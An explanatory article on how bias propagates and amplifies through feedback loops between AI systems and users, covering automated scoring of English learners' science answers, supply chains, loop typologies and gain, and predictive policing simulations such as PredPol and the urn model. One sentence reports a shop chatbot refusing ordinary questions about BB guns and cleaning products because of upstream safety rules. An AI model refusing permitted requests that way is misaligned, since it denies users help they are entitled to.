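# How bias spreads and grows through feedback between AI systems and the people who use them

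## How bias moves between data, models and people

AI systems that score, rank or predict work from records of past cases, such as exam answers with their marks, loans with their repayment histories, or films that viewers did or did not finish. People act on the output, and their actions leave new records. If those records go into the next version of the system, the earlier output has helped produce the later input, which makes the process a feedback loop. Researchers have studied feedback loops in policing, lending, medicine, hiring and online recommendation, largely because a loop may amplify a bias that enters at one point.

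Bias, in the broad sense, is a systematic error or skew in a judgement, a dataset or a decision. Kitchen scales are biased if they read fifty grams heavy every time, but only imprecise if their readings vary at random around the true weight. Some writers on computing use the word more narrowly. In *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996) reserved it for technology that "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others, so a skew with no unfair result would not count. The broad sense makes it easier to follow a skew through a system, because a skew that does no harm in a dataset may do a good deal of harm two steps later.

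### The elements, and who controls them

Grade 8 pupils write short answers for the California Science Test, and human markers give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give the marks instead, and compared its marking of pupils who were still learning English with its marking of everyone else.

Suppose a school district buys such a model, and teachers use its marks to decide who joins an advanced science class. This scenario is hypothetical, as the study ends with the marks. The pupils come from a society where schooling and proficiency in English are unequal. The data are pupils' past answers and the marks that people gave those answers, and the model is the program fitted to those data. The deployment setting is the district, with its rules for using marks. Teachers are the human decision-makers. The pupils are the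 people affected, and they will also write next year's answers.

Bias can pass along any of the links between data, models and people. If markers mistake awkward English for weak science, their marks contain the error, a model trained on those marks reproduces it, and a teacher who trusts the model acts on it. This is called propagation, a term that doesn't imply that the bias grows or returns to its source. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) describe bias passing from social structures to large datasets, then to trained models, then to effects on society.

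Different organisations usually control different parts of that route. Together they form the AI value chain, or supply chain. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, applies the term to everyone who supplies inputs for AI, helps build and run it, or uses it. In the school example, one firm might train a general language model, a second might adapt it to science answers, and a school district might install it for its teachers.

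Knowledge of an AI system is split unevenly among those who develop, deploy and use it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know where their models are weak but not how customers will use them. The firms that deploy a model are often smaller and less skilled, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. Users know their own purposes best but may know nothing about faults introduced during development or deployment.

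The origin of a bias is hard to find when a product is built through a chain of datasets and models. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) draws this chain as a graph, with an arrow from each dataset or model to whatever someone built from it, and argues that nobody can easily separate out one component's contribution given only the finished model. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a similar problem with system prompts, the standing instructions that companies place ahead of a user's text. Each organisation in a chain can add instructions but can see only its own. If the product starts to treat some group worse, no single firm can tell whether its own instructions, an earlier firm's, or the combination caused this.

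An upstream choice may also cause no skew until it is applied in a new setting. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives the example of a shop's chatbot that refuses ordinary questions about BB guns or cleaning products because the supplier of the underlying model wrote its safety rules with other uses in mind. Upstream efforts to make a model fair do not reliably last either. Hopkins and colleagues found that when a base model satisfied a fairness criterion, a later developer could undo this by training the model further, though doing so compromised other aims.

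### Copied bias, enlarged bias and growing bias

Discussions of AI "making bias worse" often conflate three processes. A model may copy the bias in its data, it may enlarge that bias during training, or the bias may grow with each round of use. Invented figures for the science test show the difference. Suppose human markers give the top mark to 25% of fluent pupils and 5% of English learners, a gap of 20 percentage points. A model that awards top marks at the same rates has copied the gap. A model that awards them to 25.5% and 4.5% has widened it to 21 points, and the extra point is amplification. If the gap grows from 21 points this year to 22 the next and 23 the year after, because each year's marks affect the following year's answers, the bias is growing through a feedback loop.

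Wang and colleagues measured the enlargement that happens in training. Their formula is

amplification = gap in the model's marks − gap in the human marks,

where the gap is the share of fluent pupils with top marks minus the share of English learners with top marks. Across five test questions it came to between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap that the human marks already contained.

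They attribute this to training, which adjusts the model to make its average error over all answers as small as possible, so each group influences the result in proportion to its size. Top-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of the data. A model can therefore reach a low average error while learning what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent pupils' work. It then gives more undeserved top marks to fluent pupils and misses more deserved ones among learners, and the effects of these two errors add up.

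The effect was statistically solid on all five questions, but the researchers deliberately trained on only 1% of the available training answers, to imitate tests with little data. Scarcity seems to be only part of the cause. When they added 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners, average amplification fell clearly on three questions, hardly changed on the fourth and rose a little on the fifth. Results varied a good deal between training runs.

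A more controlled experiment shows that bias amplification is far from automatic. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, took standard collections of small images and randomly divided the image categories into a positive and a negative class. They then inverted some of the images, so that inverted and ordinary images stood in for two social groups. They inverted more of the negative images than of the positive ones, which made an image's group a clue to its class, and they controlled how strong that clue was.

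The models added no bias when the data had none. When the data were partly biased, the models consistently relied on the clue more than the data warranted. When the data were completely biased, the models could not increase the bias, and on one collection their predictions were slightly less biased than the data, probably because they sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted. Model size affected the results in two ways. Small models fell back on the easy clue, while large ones had enough capacity to use it in addition to the real features. When class was easier to recognise than group, early training reduced the bias.

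Theory supports part of this account. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved in *When majority rules, minority loses* that when groups are unequal in size and variability, training can spend a long stretch learning little beyond the majority's traits. They also derived a minimum amount of further training needed to get past that stage.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test with training data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to be in the high-risk class in the training data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The test used a stand-in for COMPAS's own formula, and it measured a ratio, whereas the school study measured a difference, so the sizes of the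 two effects are not comparable.

Amplification scores also don't measure bias that is already in the labels. Hall and colleagues point out that a score of zero means only that predictions are as biased as the labels. If human markers were unfair to English learners, a model that copied their marks perfectly would score zero.

All of these experiments are single passes that end once the model has made its predictions. None of them feeds people's changed behaviour back into the model, so their results don't show what would happen if it were fed back.

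### Bias that appears only in use

In the 1990s, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum developed a typology, summarised by Friedman and colleagues, that sorts biases by where they arise. Pre-existing bias comes from society, organisations or the designers themselves, and usually exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the design, either through the limits of the equipment or through the attempt to force human matters into numbers. Emergent bias arises only when real people use the system, typically after knowledge, values or the population of users have changed. Their example is American educational software built around competitive games, which can disadvantage pupils whose culture prizes cooperation.

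All three kinds of bias could occur in the science test. A marker's prejudice is a pre-existing bias. Scoring a paragraph of reasoning as 0, 1 or 2 points may add technical bias. If the district later takes in many new arrivals whose English differs from anything in the training data, the bias against them is emergent.

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) reinterpreted emergent bias as a feedback phenomenon. A system acts on its environment, observes it, perhaps updates its model, and acts again, so bias can build up over time. This view is useful for systems that keep learning, but it is narrower than the original idea. The competitive game has emergent bias without a feedback loop, because it disadvantages some pupils without collecting any data from them. Feedback can also carry the other kinds of bias. For example, a marker's prejudice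 that entered the first dataset may pass through the loop many times.

### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies the ways an automated decision can affect the system that produced it. The paper divides decision-making into stages. A person enters the pool of cases with real characteristics, such as knowledge of science, which the system can observe only through measurable features, such as the words in an answer. A model fitted to past cases uses these features to make a prediction, which leads to a decision, and there may later be an outcome to record. The decision can affect the pool of cases, the person's characteristics, the features, the model or the outcome, and each of these five feedback loops is named after the stage it affects. Prediction has no loop of its own because it only applies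 the model to a new case. The classification covered all the examples in the 24 papers that the researchers reviewed.

They link the loops to three kinds of bias. Representation bias occurs when the data do not match the population. Historical bias occurs when the data accurately describe a world shaped by earlier unfair treatment. Measurement bias occurs when the recorded features or outcomes reflect what they are meant to measure less accurately for some groups than for others.

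| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the pool | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so later recordings come from native speakers | Representation |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement |
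| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A lender charges more because default looks likely, and the higher rate makes default likelier | Measurement |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them | Representation |

The hiring example involves selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through. Police patrol data have a similar gap, because officers find crime where they are sent to look.

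An individual loop changes a person's real characteristics, while a feature loop changes only the recorded ones. If a low mark puts a pupil in a slower class, and the pupil therefore learns less science, the loop is individual. If the pupil instead picks up phrases that the model rewards, but learns no more science, it is a feature loop. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when it runs through this kind of strategic behaviour, and they admit that the two kinds of change are often hard to tell apart. A test that compares marks with knowledge would not detect the individual loop, because the pupil's low mark the next year is accurate, even though the first mark helped to cause it.

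Several loops can run at once in the same system. All of them are forms of performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts.

A loop can also reduce bias. In a simulated recommender, Pagan and colleagues started with a feature that understated one group's interest, and the feature loop gradually removed the error because each round brought in accurate new information. A school district might get the same benefit if teachers carefully re-marked disputed answers and the corrected marks went into the next training set. Re-marking would help much less if the teachers had already seen the model's score and deferred to it.

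### Gain

Whether a circulating bias fades, settles or runs away depends largely on the loop's gain, the factor by which one full round multiplies the bias already present. Each round may also add some fresh bias from outside, for instance from new markers with old habits. In the simplest model,

next bias = gain × present bias + new bias added each round.

The table follows this rule from a start of zero, with one percentage point of new bias in every round.

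| Gain | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 6.5 | settles at 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | grows without limit |

The bias stops changing when the amount that fades in a round equals the amount added. If *b* is the bias, *g* is the gain and *c* is the new bias added each round, this happens when *b* = *gb* + *c*, or *b* = *c* / (1 − *g*). With one point of new bias per round, the bias settles at 2 points for a gain of 0.5 and at 10 points for a gain of 0.9. At a gain of exactly 1, nothing fades and the bias rises by one point every round. Above 1, the existing bias would grow each round even if no new bias were added.

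Early growth is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop. After three rounds, loops with gains of 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only 0.6 points, which most real measurements would miss, yet the first eventually levels off and the second keeps growing. The same loop can also raise or lower bias, depending on where the bias starts. With a gain of 0.5, a bias that starts at 5 points falls to 3.5, then 2.75, and eventually to 2, while a bias that starts at zero rises to the same level.

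The formula also separates two kinds of remedy, reducing the new bias and reducing the gain. In the loop with a gain of 0.9, halving the new bias halves the final level, from 10 points to 5. Cutting the gain to 0.5 instead lowers the final level from 10 points to 2.

A feedback loop can shrink bias even when the model inside it amplifies bias, because the gain also depends on the other links in the loop. Wang and colleagues found that training multiplied the gap in top marks by 1.03 to 1.09. If every other link passed the gap on in full, the gain would be above 1 and the gap would keep growing. But suppose, using invented fractions, that teachers follow the marks half the time and that a fifth of the next training set comes from pupils whom those decisions affected. If each link simply multiplies the gap, the gain is at most 1.09 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.11, and most of the old bias disappears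 in each round.

Real loops need not be linear. A gap between two percentages cannot exceed 100 points, yet a gain of 1.1 would push it past that limit in the 26th round, so the gain must fall at some point. In the image experiments, for example, amplification vanished when the data were already fully biased, so the multiplier depended on the amount of bias present. Pagan and colleagues note that a reinforcing loop is certain to be unstable only if it is linear, and that saturation can stabilize it. The stable state may still be biased, as it plainly was in several of their simulated loops. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that data from outside a cycle may also dampen it.

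### When a loop closes

These calculations apply only if there is a feedback loop. For that, someone must act on the system's output, the action must change later records, and those records must reach a model, either as training data or as input to a later prediction.

Any of these links can fail in the school example. Teachers may ignore the marks, or they may act on them without much change in the answers pupils write. Or the developer may retrain the model only on answers from a random sample of pupils, whatever their marks. In that last case, the way the data are selected no longer depends on the decisions, so by Pagan and colleagues' definition there is no model loop, however often the developer retrains the model. An individual loop could remain, because pupils whom the marks had sent to a slower class might write weaker answers, which the model would then score. An outcome loop closes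 only if someone uses the altered outcome again.

Wang and colleagues propose a feedback loop in their own case, in which low marks could discourage English learners, who would then produce fewer strong answers for the next dataset. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they measured only the amplification in the model and none of the later steps.

Each link requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers can determine whether people act on an output by randomly assigning them different outputs, and logs of how often staff overrule a system show what happens in ordinary use. To find out whether the action changes the records, researchers need data from before and after the system arrived, preferably along with data from a similar place that didn't use it, because records change for many other reasons. To find out whether the records reach a model, they need contracts, data inventories and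 training logs, because studies of behaviour can't answer that question.

Evidence for each link doesn't show how the whole loop behaves over time. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that studies of people and machines may need to follow both over several rounds. They cite an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles with automatic help in braking or steering. The experimenters tracked the drivers over successive rounds, and again after the help was turned off, and found effects on the give-and-take between them that a measure of immediate performance would have missed. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction between tests on a fixed dataset, which detect the bias present at one moment, and live or simulated tests, which can show how a loop increases it.

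Proofs and simulations are more limited. They show what follows if the links hold with given strengths, and they are often the only way to look many rounds ahead, but the strengths have to come from other evidence. That evidence is hard to obtain in practice because the information is split between organizations in the value chain. A school district can find out whether its teachers follow the AI system's marks, but only the developer knows whether those pupils' answers went into the next training set.

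## Crime forecasts: models and simulations of the feedback loop

Place-based crime forecasts estimate where crime is likely to happen, usually for small areas of a city and for the coming day or shift. They use the type, place and time of recorded crimes to rank areas, and commanders send patrols to those near the top. A feedback loop forms if the patrols find crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded and the next forecast uses those records.

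Police records include both discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, and reported incidents, which residents report to the police. Officers can only discover crimes in places they visit, so discoveries depend directly on the last forecast (another case of selective labels). Reports depend on it much less, so the strength of the feedback loop depends largely on the ratio of discovered to reported incidents.

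### PredPol's aftershock formula

Much of the research examines PredPol, an American commercial system, because its developers published their method. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the version tested in Los Angeles. It split each police division into boxes 150 metres square, about the size of a city block. At four each morning it fitted a formula to the previous 365 days of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. Officers then received a map of the 20 boxes where it forecast the most crime.

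The formula comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others more likely for a while. For box *n* at time *t*, the forecast rate of crime is

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier recorded crimes in the box, and *t*ᵢ is the time of each.

The background rate, μₙ, is the box's steady level of crime. It is high if the box had many recorded crimes over the past year. The rest of the formula adds an aftershock for each earlier crime. Theta (θ) is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off, so a value of 0.2 means one further crime for every five. Omega (ω) controls how quickly the effect fades, and the average delay before an aftershock is 1/ω days.

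Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 (all invented values). A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, and one ten days ago adds about 0.007. The forecast is then about 0.045 crimes a day, more than double the background rate.

The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the records. It calculates how likely each crime is to be an aftershock of each earlier one, uses those probabilities to revise the three estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

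The formula has no term for patrols. Mohler and colleagues note that police may interrupt a chain of aftershocks, which the model leaves out. The model also treats a crime that officers found because the map sent them there like any other crime, so the record can raise the forecast for some days through the aftershock term and for a year through the background rate. The highest-ranked boxes were fairly stable. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of a day's boxes came up again the next day, and 62% were still on the map after 30 days. This may only mean that crime itself stays in the same places, but if patrols do add records, they add most of them there.

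### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the published formula on drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug crime has the advantage that it can be estimated from health surveys, without police data. Lum and Isaac combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the city, to estimate the number of drug users in each grid square.

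Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland and varied mainly with population density, but drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two areas, whose residents are largely non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then computed a forecast for every day of 2011 and counted how often each square was targeted. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. This part of the study does not include a feedback loop, because the hypothetical patrols do not change the records.

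To simulate the feedback, they assumed that officers find more crime where they spend more time. Each day they added 20% to the crimes observed in the targeted squares and used the enlarged data for the next day's forecast. They tracked the ratio of the forecast crime rate in targeted squares to the rate elsewhere. With the extra crimes, this ratio rose further and further above the ratio from the original data, so the forecasts placed a growing share of the city's crime in squares that were already targets.

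The feedback result depends on the 20% figure, which is an assumption. That figure also limits how far the loop can go, because the extra crimes are a fixed fraction of those observed. A square targeted every day would end up with about a fifth more records than it would otherwise have. Within that limit, the simulation shows that the formula passes the added skew on to later forecasts.

Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may be a poor map of drug crime, and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime anyway. Lum, who worked on the study at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replied in the group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that research suggests most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. She added that the feedback result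 would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because extra records from targeted squares would skew a dataset that had started out representative. She is right about the feedback result, but the comparison between policing and drug use does depend on the survey estimates. The next model shows why the choice of drug crime also matters.

### An urn with two areas

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a model simple enough to prove results about. Each day, one officer patrols either area A or area B. An urn holds one red ball for each recorded crime in A and one black ball for each in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the area it stands for, and puts the ball back, so an area's chance of being patrolled equals its share of the recorded crimes. On finding a crime there, the officer adds another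 ball of the same colour.

In the simplest version of the model, the records include only crimes the officer discovers, and the officer finds crime in each area at the true rate. The second assumption favors the system because it rules out prejudice and uneven detection. Ensign and colleagues judge the outcome by whether each area's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates, so that each should get half the patrols. If the urn holds *N* balls and a share *x* of them belongs to A, the next record comes from A with probability *x*. The expected share after that record is

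(*xN* + *x*) / (*N* + 1) = *x*.

The share changes at random, with no tendency towards one half or any other value. Each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, so the changes shrink and the share settles.

The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With many balls, the draw lands close to the starting share. Two Oakland areas in the study had 609 and 379 past records. If crime were equal in both, the area with more records would still almost always end up with between 58% and 65% of the patrols, however long the process ran. The original skew stays in the data, and the gain in the simple loop equation is exactly 1.

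If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the correct share for A is 10/21, or 47.6%. When the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, the probability that the next record comes from A is also 47.6%. But patrols follow the records, so once A's share of the records has dropped to 47.6%, its chance of supplying the next one is only 45.2%, and the share keeps falling. It can stay constant only at 0% or 100%, and even a single record from B is enough to start it falling from 100%. Using a theorem by the mathematician Henrik Renlund, Ensign and colleagues proved that all patrols go to B in the long run, even though the officer finds crime there only one percentage point more often.

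Some police commanders might accept that outcome, since hot-spot policing deliberately concentrates patrols where crime is highest. But the records would also show almost no crime in A, even though the real rate there is ten-elevenths of the rate in B.

### How slowly the extreme arrives

The proof concerns the limit, and with rates this close the limit is extremely far away. On average, when B's records grow by 1%, A's grow by 10/11 of 1%. A's records are therefore proportional to B's records raised to the power 10/11, and the ratio of A's to B's is proportional to

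(B's records)^(−1/11).

To halve that ratio, B's records must multiply by 2¹¹, or 2,048. If each area started with 100 records, A's share of patrols would fall from a half to a third only after B had about 205,000 records and A about 102,000. At 100 patrol visits a day, that would take roughly 79 years.

The feedback loop runs faster when crime rates differ more or when forecasts use only recent records. Ensign and colleagues estimated drug use in two Oakland areas at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and at those rates the ratio halves once there are about 19 times as many records. If each forecast used only the latest batch of records, and the batches were large, the ratio in the 10% and 11% example would be multiplied by 10/11 each round and would halve in a little over seven rounds. PredPol's 365-day window falls between keeping every record and keeping only the latest batch. Old records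 slow the loop because they outweigh new ones, but they also preserve any initial skew.

### Why reported incidents weaken the loop

Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. An area that police no longer patrol therefore still gains records, and A's share can no longer fall to zero.

Let *d* be the weight of discoveries in the data and *r* the weight of reports, with *d* + *r* = 1. Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in the two areas, and assume that both discoveries and reports occur at those rates. Area A's share *x* stops changing when its share of new records equals its share of old ones:

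*x* = (*dax* + *ra*) / (*d*[*ax* + *b*(1 − *x*)] + *r*[*a* + *b*]).

The top line counts new records from area A, and the bottom line counts those from both areas. Discoveries in A depend on *x*, the chance of a patrol, but reports don't.

With *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.11 and equal weights, the equation simplifies to *x*² − 22*x* + 10 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 11 − √111, or 0.464, so A gets 46.4% of patrols, 1.2 points below its correct share. If discoveries get 95% of the weight, the equation becomes 19*x*² − 40*x* + 10 = 0, and A gets 29.0%.

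| Weight of discoveries | Area A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 80% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 29.0% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

Most of the distortion appears in the bottom rows of the table. Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reports can weaken runaway feedback but not remove it entirely. In this example, though, a modest number of accurate reports removes most of it.

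The reason is the gain, the factor by which one round multiplies any error in the patrol shares. If crime rates are again equal and each forecast uses only the latest round of records, the gain is *d* / (*d* + 2*r*). This is 1 with discoveries alone, about 0.90 when discoveries have a weight of 95%, and one third when the weights are equal. With equal weights, an area with 80% of the patrols instead of 50% would get 60% in the next round and 53% in the one after.

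Lum and Isaac's choice of drug crime matters because drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so its records come mainly from officers. The owner of a stolen car, by contrast, has a reason to report the theft, because they can claim insurance. A feedback loop that is strong for drug offences could therefore be weak for the crimes PredPol usually targets.

The calculation also assumes that reports track real crime and don't respond to policing. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) collects evidence against both assumptions. In Steven Levitt's analysis of 26 large American cities, having 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% higher reporting rate for household larceny. That would strengthen the loop if it also held between neighbourhoods. But in Milwaukee, minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank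 Jude, so harsh policing can also reduce records in the places where it happens.

### Always patrolling the top-ranked area

In the urn model, the officer goes to each area in proportion to its records. PredPol's map in Los Angeles was closer to a cut-off, because it showed only the top 20 boxes. The equivalent rule in the two-area model sends the officer to whichever area has more records.

When only discoveries add to the records, the top-ranked rule keeps sending the officer to whichever area was ahead at the beginning. If A starts with 51 records and B with 50, the officer goes to A every day, B never gains another record, and A stays ahead for ever, even though B has more crime. The proportional urn, by contrast, eventually favours the area with the higher crime rate.

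Reports also help less under the top-ranked rule. While all patrols go to A, its records grow by 0.10 a day, and B's grow by 0.11 times the weight given to reports. B can catch up only if that weight is above 10/11, or about 91%. With equal weights, the proportional rule was off by 1.2 points, but the top-ranked rule would leave B without any patrols. How a department turns a forecast into patrols can therefore matter more than the forecast.

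### Correcting the input data

Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy that requires no change to the forecasting software. Before a discovered incident enters the data, the police department discards it with a probability equal to the chance that a patrol would visit that area. The data therefore include a smaller share of the incidents discovered in areas that officers visit more often.

Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and A gets 900 of every 1,000 patrol visits. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. In general, if A's share of patrols is *x* and the crime rates in A and B are *a* and *b*, the department adds records from A at the rate *x* × *a* × (1 − *x*) and from B at the rate (1 − *x*) × *b* × *x*. Both rates contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so the ratio of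 the records equals the ratio of the crime rates.

Survey statisticians have long used a related method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which keeps every observation but weights it in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Discarding records has the same purpose but wastes more data, leaving 82 of 100 discoveries unused in the example above.

Reports don't need this filter, because they don't depend on where the officer went. When the data contain both reports and discoveries, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discoveries. They count reports from the unvisited area at full weight to make up for the discoveries no officer was there to make.

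They tested the correction with Lum and Isaac's data on three areas of Oakland: the one with the most drug records (609), the one with the second most (379), and a randomly chosen one with only seven. They treated the estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates, which meant the top area should get 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second area and 61.0% when paired with the random one. They ran the urn model 1,000 times, for 1,000 simulated days each, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory.

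The uncorrected urn sent all patrols to the top area in both pairings when it used only discoveries. When it gave discoveries and reports equal weight, it settled closer to the correct shares but still missed them; the formula above gives 59.9% and 65.9%. The corrected urn settled around the correct shares in every case.

A second test used PredPol's formula, fitted each day to the previous 180 days of data, in 300 one-year runs. The uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. The corrected ones fluctuated widely around it. In these runs, the officer's destination was drawn at random, weighted by the forecasts, so lower-ranked areas could still be visited, unlike with a map that shows only the top-ranked boxes. If officers always went to the top-ranked area, the correction couldn't work, because the department would discard every record from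 that area.

The correction also removes only the bias that comes from where patrols go. It recovers the rate at which officers discover crime, which is only assumed to equal the crime rate. If officers visit two areas equally often but record more offences in one because they search more people there, the corrected data will still contain that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might fail in such cases.

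### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulations

*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), relaxes some of these assumptions. The agency simulated fictional cities in which it could set the true crime rate, the share of crimes that residents report, and the chance that a patrol notices a crime. It took some of the values from European crime statistics and victim surveys.

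The first simulation had two districts with equal crime, and at the start 20% of patrols went to the first and 80% to the second. When patrols followed each district's share of past records, the split stayed at 20/80, much as the urn model predicts for a large stock of starting data. The agency then replaced that rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, and after about 40 weeks all the patrols were in the second district.

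Naive Bayes produced a runaway feedback loop even when both crime and patrols started out equal. In five of ten such runs, all patrols ended up in the first district, and in the other five they ended up in the second. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach that point, and one took more than 400. FRA attributes this to machine-learning models' tendency to overreact to small chance differences in their data. A proportional rule leaves a chance lead unchanged, while a model that overreacts enlarges it, so the gain is above 1. Logistic regression, another simple method, behaved the same way.

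A runaway loop does not require machine learning, however. The proportional rule also produced one when the districts had different crime rates and residents reported few or no crimes, as in Ensign and colleagues' proof.

The agency also varied the conditions that the urn model holds equal. When residents reported nothing, patrols could all end up in the district with less crime if crime there was easier to see. The urn model gives the same result if its crime rates are read as the rates at which officers discover crime. For example, if officers notice 60% of crimes in an area with a crime rate of 10%, and 50% in an area with a rate of 11%, they discover crime at rates of 6% and 5.5%, so patrols end up in the safer area. Equal reporting rates in both districts made runaway loops less likely, but if one district's residents were more than twice as likely to report crimes, and true crime was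 nearly equal, most patrols could go to the district with less crime.

A second set of simulations used the published PredPol formula, though the agency cautions that the commercial product may differ. The simulated city had 25 cells, and the five with the highest forecasts each day received five times as many patrols as the others. A patrol made officers five times as likely to detect a crime. All cells had the same true crime rate, but five began with higher historical figures. Over the first simulated year, the estimates for those five rose and the rest fell. In the second year the pattern held steady apart from random fluctuations, presumably because the five-to-one limit on patrols also limits how many extra crimes they can record.

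The agency then started the model with accurate historical data, but after a year the model still overestimated crime in the top-ranked cells. The same happened on a larger grid built from car thefts in 138 parts of Berlin. Cleaning the old records would not be enough, because sending patrols to the top-ranked cells skews the data again even when the starting records are accurate. FRA had some success with regularisation, a penalty that keeps predictions from becoming extreme, and recommends combining it with higher reporting rates and Ensign and colleagues' filter. All its simulations were fully automatic, so no commander could question a forecast.

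### Forecasting against ordinary hot-spot maps in Baltimore

None of these simulations compares forecasting with what police would do without it. Departments have long mapped recent crimes and patrolled the densest clusters, which can also create a feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated both approaches in Baltimore. They compared the PredPol formula with hot-spot maps made by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each past crime and adds the bumps up. One version of the map used a month of records, and another used a year or more.

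The simulation began with real crime records and ran for 300 days from January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. The new records consisted of these detections and, in half the runs, residents' reports, simulated as a random 40% of all crimes. The researchers also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the crimes covered (all types or aggravated assault only), which made eight settings, each run 20 times.

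PredPol did better on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap in patrols relative to crime between Black and White neighbourhoods in six settings, and it spread patrols most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six.

The trends were less favourable. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in three under the map covering a longer period. By the last day, the longer-period map detected the most crime in six settings. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the ranking might reverse in a longer simulation, but they did not run one because they would have had difficulty separating the effects of feedback from changes in crime itself.

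The direction of the racial skew depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it covered all crimes. In some settings the racial gap narrowed for a time, but only where patrols drifted towards the group that had fewer at the start. The gap might later have reopened, with that group getting more patrols.

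These results depend on treating Baltimore's crime records as a complete list of its crimes. If the police had recorded too few offences in White neighbourhoods, or too many minor ones in Black neighbourhoods, the simulation would treat the skewed records as the true pattern of crime, and a system that reproduced the skew would look accurate and fair. The study therefore can't test for the kind of bias that Lum and Isaac looked for in Oakland. It also applies one reporting rate to the whole city. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others in which reporting rates varied by district. In that simulation, districts where victims were less likely to report crimes got fewer predicted hot spots whatever their real crime level, even without feedback from patrols.

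In a control experiment, Chapman and others scattered invented crimes at random and sent police to the ten areas that PredPol's formula ranked highest. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 days. When the researchers stopped the patrols from affecting the data, none appeared.

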